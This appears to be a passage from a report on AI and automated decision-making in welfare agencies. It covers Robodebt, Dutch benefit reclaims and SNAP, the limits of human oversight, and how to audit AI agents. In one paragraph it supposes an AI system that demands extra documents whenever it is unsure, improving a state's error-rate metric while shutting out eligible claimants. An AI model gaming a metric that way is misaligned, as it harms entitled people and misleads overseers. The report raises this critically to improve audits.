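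Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a restriction an agency can avoid by having somebody press a button. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. The documents rarely cite evidence that human oversight works.

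The research that Green reviewed mostly suggests that human oversight does not reliably correct software's errors. People follow wrong advice from software and override good advice, and explaining how a program reached a result can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Police officers in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches three times as often as the matches were right. There are exceptions, such as an evaluation in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

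Green also objects that human oversight shifts the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An official who clicks "approve" on a benefit debt could likewise be blamed for a system that somebody else chose.

Much of this research predates language models, and some of it concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A benefit debt is easier to check, because a payslip can show whether it is owed. Two recent experiments are closer to the benefit case.

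*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Thirty-one worked alone, while 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had set at one of ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 per cent right, and those whose chatbot was at least 96 per cent accurate got 76 per cent.

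The advice helped, but the caseworkers could not tell when to trust it. Their opinion of their chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct answers on those questions by 18 percentage points, from 38 per cent. They did the most harm on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided. The best chatbots were at least 96 per cent accurate, but caseworkers who made the final decision with their advice got only 76 per cent of answers right. Officials who specialise in one benefit would probably do better than these caseworkers, who cover many programmes.

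Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of work with a plainly wrong mark. The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10, but the right mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. The researchers attributed the proposed mark either to a colleague or to an AI system.

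When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22 per cent further from the right one if they believed it came from an AI system rather than a colleague. When it was too lenient, the supposed source made no clear difference. A demand for money that somebody does not owe is a harsh error. Another worry is that the teachers left roughly half of an obvious error uncorrected, whoever had supposedly made it. The harsh mark was 3 points too low, and on raw averages the teachers' marks were still about 1.4 points off when they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 points off when they thought an AI system had.

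The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

The evidence is mixed. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found that people deferred too readily to software and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four of the others tested experts on work that suited them. The Greek teachers were also experts, but they were answering a survey that did not affect any pupil's marks. Checkers with the knowledge, time and motivation to disagree can probably do much better than these experiments suggest.

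Time is the hardest of these to provide. The Los Angeles caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question. At that speed, six people could approve the 20,000 letters a week that Robodebt sent at its peak. Examining the same cases the old way would have taken 52 times the department's previous capacity. An agency that automates to save labour and then promises a human check will be tempted to hire only enough people for quick approvals.

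If an agency relies on a check like this, it should measure how well the check works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training staff on cases that are known to be wrong, and making sure that staff whose managers count cases do not harm their careers by overriding the system. A supervisor could also add a few deliberately wrong decisions to the queue each week and record how many staff catch.

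### What welfare agencies use AI for now

The two Australian departments behind Robodebt are cautious about using AI. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that scans claims for disaster payments, stops suspicious ones from being paid automatically and sends them to a fraud analyst, but does not decide claims. The Department of Social Services says, in a statement collected by ANU Cybernetics, that it does not use AI to make decisions or detect fraud.

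Services Australia has also trialled a model on its backlog of potential Centrelink debts. According to Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*, the model predicted which cases would turn out to involve no debt, about 7 per cent of the total, and the agency gave those to junior staff because they were easy to resolve. This use is fairly safe because staff who follow a wrong prediction are likely to miss a real debt rather than invent one. A second trial looked for identity theft, and InnovationAus' *Centrelink decision-making based on AI still a 'long way off'* reported that neither tool made decisions.

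American states have a stronger incentive to move quickly. Under a 2025 law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to cover 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the benefit's cost. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026). Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags possible problems in individual cases. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) describes an AI company and a non-profit developing tools to help caseworkers apply the rules.

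*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a system in which a language model reads every file before payment and flags specific discrepancies for staff. In the simulation, checking cases chosen only by a statistical risk score, as in the Dutch scheme, cost about seven times as much as combining the score with these flags. The simulation assumes that the model finds 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 per cent of its flags are right. Nobody has yet shown that accuracy in a working agency.

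In the Netherlands, some caseworkers use a decision tool named Avola but make the final decision themselves. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) warns that because the tool appears simply to implement the law, caseworkers may trust it too much and wrongly deny benefits. South Africa went further and automated the vetting of applicants for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional, and the government's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

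Most of these systems flag or advise, and staff make the decision. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on humanitarian aid, makes this a requirement. The system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This is a good requirement because it prevents the most harmful kind of error from happening automatically. But the Dutch risk-classification model already met it, because the rejections were made by staff, who were bound by the all-or-nothing rule.

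### Conditions for directing by policy

Green proposes instead that an agency should have to justify in writing, before it starts, why software is suitable for the decision and show evidence that any planned human check works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He suggests relying mainly on software only where the decision needs little discretion and the software has proved trustworthy. Robodebt fails that standard because its software was not trustworthy, and the Dutch reclaims fail it because deciding what a family should repay called for discretion.

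Besides giving approval at the start, the people in charge have to learn what happens afterwards. The two schemes suggest six conditions under which directing decisions by policy could be adequate.

An independent lawyer should check that the instructions the agent will actually receive are lawful. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a description that left out its central method. Reading the instructions will not show how a model interprets a vague phrase, which is one reason to test the model too.

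**A test on real cases before launch.** *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a survey of users, or a comparison with old files alone, can make an AI tool look more helpful than it is. Eight officials in Colorado wrote follow-up questions for 200 past unemployment claims, using an AI tool in some weeks and not in others. Quality reviewers compared the results without knowing which was which. They preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31 per cent. All eight officials called the tool useful, but it did not improve the questions they wrote and saved them an average of four seconds.

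Human Services could have run an even simpler test. Its officers had already obtained real pay records in thousands of completed reviews, and running the averaging formula on those files would have shown how often it produced a false debt, without sending any new letters. The reviewed cases were the riskiest ones, so the result would not have applied directly to the rest, but it would have been a clear warning.

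Regular sample audits have to continue after launch, and staff should repeat them whenever the instructions or the underlying model change. A supplier's update can alter an agent's behaviour even when nobody in the agency has changed the policy.

The agency should use appeal results to correct the rule behind the decisions. When a tribunal reverses a decision, someone should record the reason and identify the other cases it applies to. The agency can also keep the reversed cases as a test set and run every new version of the system on them before deploying it.

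People must be able to reach a human who can change the decision without first producing payslips or waiting three hours. The AI agent should also refer cases to that human itself when evidence is missing, because people in the worst circumstances often do not ask. It should never treat silence as agreement, which Robodebt did.

An operation run by AI needs a named person who can stop it. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* names the post of its accountable official for AI, the General Manager for Telecommunication Modernisation, Automation and Architecture, who oversees high-risk uses and compliance with government policy. Naming a post is an improvement on Robodebt, but Robodebt's main flaw was in social security law, and a technology manager might not have seen it. Whoever holds such a post needs to receive the audit results directly and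 have the authority to stop the letters. It would help to set the threshold for stopping in advance, for example at 5 per cent false debts, because once the savings are in the budget, officials will always have a reason to wait for more data.

### An audit of 500 cases

Before Robodebt, Human Services could have run an adequate audit with fewer than 1,000 cases. Fully examining a random 500 of the 866,857 would have equalled 2.5 per cent of the reviews done in a normal year, or a little over a week's work.

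Suppose that the system would have raised a debt in every case, and that 30 per cent of those debts were false. The usual margin of error, which holds for 95 samples in 100, is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The audit would therefore have put the share of false debts at roughly 26 to 34 per cent, or 225,000 to 295,000 people. If only 70 per cent of the cases had ended in a debt, as in the pilots, the margin of error would have been about 5 percentage points. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, so a sample of 500 would be nearly as precise for ten million decisions.

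A sample this small can easily miss rare errors. Even if the auditors had found no false debts, the true rate could still have been 0.6 per cent, or about 5,200 people. An error affecting one case in a thousand would have had about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. Complaints and appeals can reveal such errors, as can extra samples from high-risk groups, such as people who never replied.

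The American SNAP programme already audits on this principle. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. According to Chohlas-Wood, auditors re-examine each household's file, interview the household again and collect new information before deciding what it should have received.

Auditors need information from outside the file. The AI reviewer in Chohlas-Wood's simulation can find a wage that a caseworker typed incorrectly, but not a job that the applicant never mentioned. Similarly, an auditor who only compared an agent's reasoning with the file would have approved many false Robodebts, because the file contained only an annual total and the calculation was correct. Auditors should also reach their own answer before they see the agent's. Green cites research in which people used an algorithm's advice better when they had to make a preliminary decision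 first.

### What an audit against the rule would miss

Even full audits would have approved most of the Dutch reclaims if the auditors had applied the law as the courts then interpreted it. The table sets out different questions for the earlier examples of a worker who lost a job halfway through the year and a parent who was €200 short.

| Auditors' question | Robodebt, A$4,225 demanded | Dutch benefit, €9,000 reclaimed |
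|---|---|---|
| Did staff or software follow the instructions? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the person owe the money under the law as then read? | No | Yes |
| Does the sum match what the person got wrong? | No, there was no mistake | No, it is 50 times the proportional reclaim |
| What did the demand do to the household? | Only asking would show | Only asking would show |

An agency that stops after the first question will find nothing wrong with either scheme. The second question reveals the problem with Robodebt, but only the third and fourth reveal the problem with the Dutch rule. Auditors cannot settle what parliament wanted, and some Dutch politicians did want the rules to be severe. Auditors can, however, show the minister whole cases, with the shortfall next to the amount demanded, and ask whether this was the intention. A memo about one group of parents, rather than a table of totals, led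 Eric Wiebes to question the rule.

The payment error rate, which now puts American states under pressure, has a similar gap. It is calculated from households that receive benefits, so it does not count people whom a state wrongly turned away. Kevin Thompson, a financial executive quoted by Blake, pointed out that stricter demands for proof could reduce spending by making benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify. An AI system that asked for another document whenever it was unsure might improve a state's error rate while keeping out people who were entitled to help. The Dutch savings target rewarded wrongful refusals in much the same way. Auditing the people a state refused, as well as those it paid, would reveal wrongful refusals.

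### Caseworkers make mistakes too

One objection to drawing lessons from the two scandals is that they encourage a comparison between AI and an ideal caseworker, when real caseworkers make many mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 per cent of SNAP denials are incorrect and that error rates in an American workers' compensation system are between 20 and 40 per cent. Requiring humans to make the decisions could lead to more wrongful refusals than using a good AI agent.

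This is a strong objection, and an agency can answer it by auditing both its staff and the agent. It can draw 500 decisions by each, examine them in the same way, and compare how many were wrong and how much harm they did. If the agent does better, keeping staff in charge of the decision for the sake of appearances would be hard to justify.

Even if AI agents and human officials made errors at the same rate, they would not be equally safe. If an agent misread a provision, the mistake would probably affect almost everyone the provision covers, as a system designer's would. The Colorado trial found signs that its tool reduced differences between officials, mainly by improving the work of the weaker ones. This consistency is a benefit as long as the standard they share is right.

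Others argue that some judgements should not go to software at all. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), which studied child-welfare records, describes social work as interpretive and dependent on context, and concludes that language models "cannot and should not replace" the judgement of front-line staff. This is convincing for deciding whether a child is safe at home, but much less so for establishing which fortnights someone worked. Benefit decisions often involve both kinds of question. An AI agent could establish the facts and grant leniency in clear cases, with only a person allowed to refuse a plea of hardship. Some people would then receive leniency they didn't deserve, and auditors could count those cases.

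Robodebt is still relevant to modern AI even though it was simple arithmetic, because in one respect the difference makes AI harder to control. Averaging worked the same way every day, so publishing the formula might have been enough to expose the problem. An AI agent may treat two similar families differently even if its instructions look reasonable, so people outside the agency would need to see the audit results as well as the instructions.
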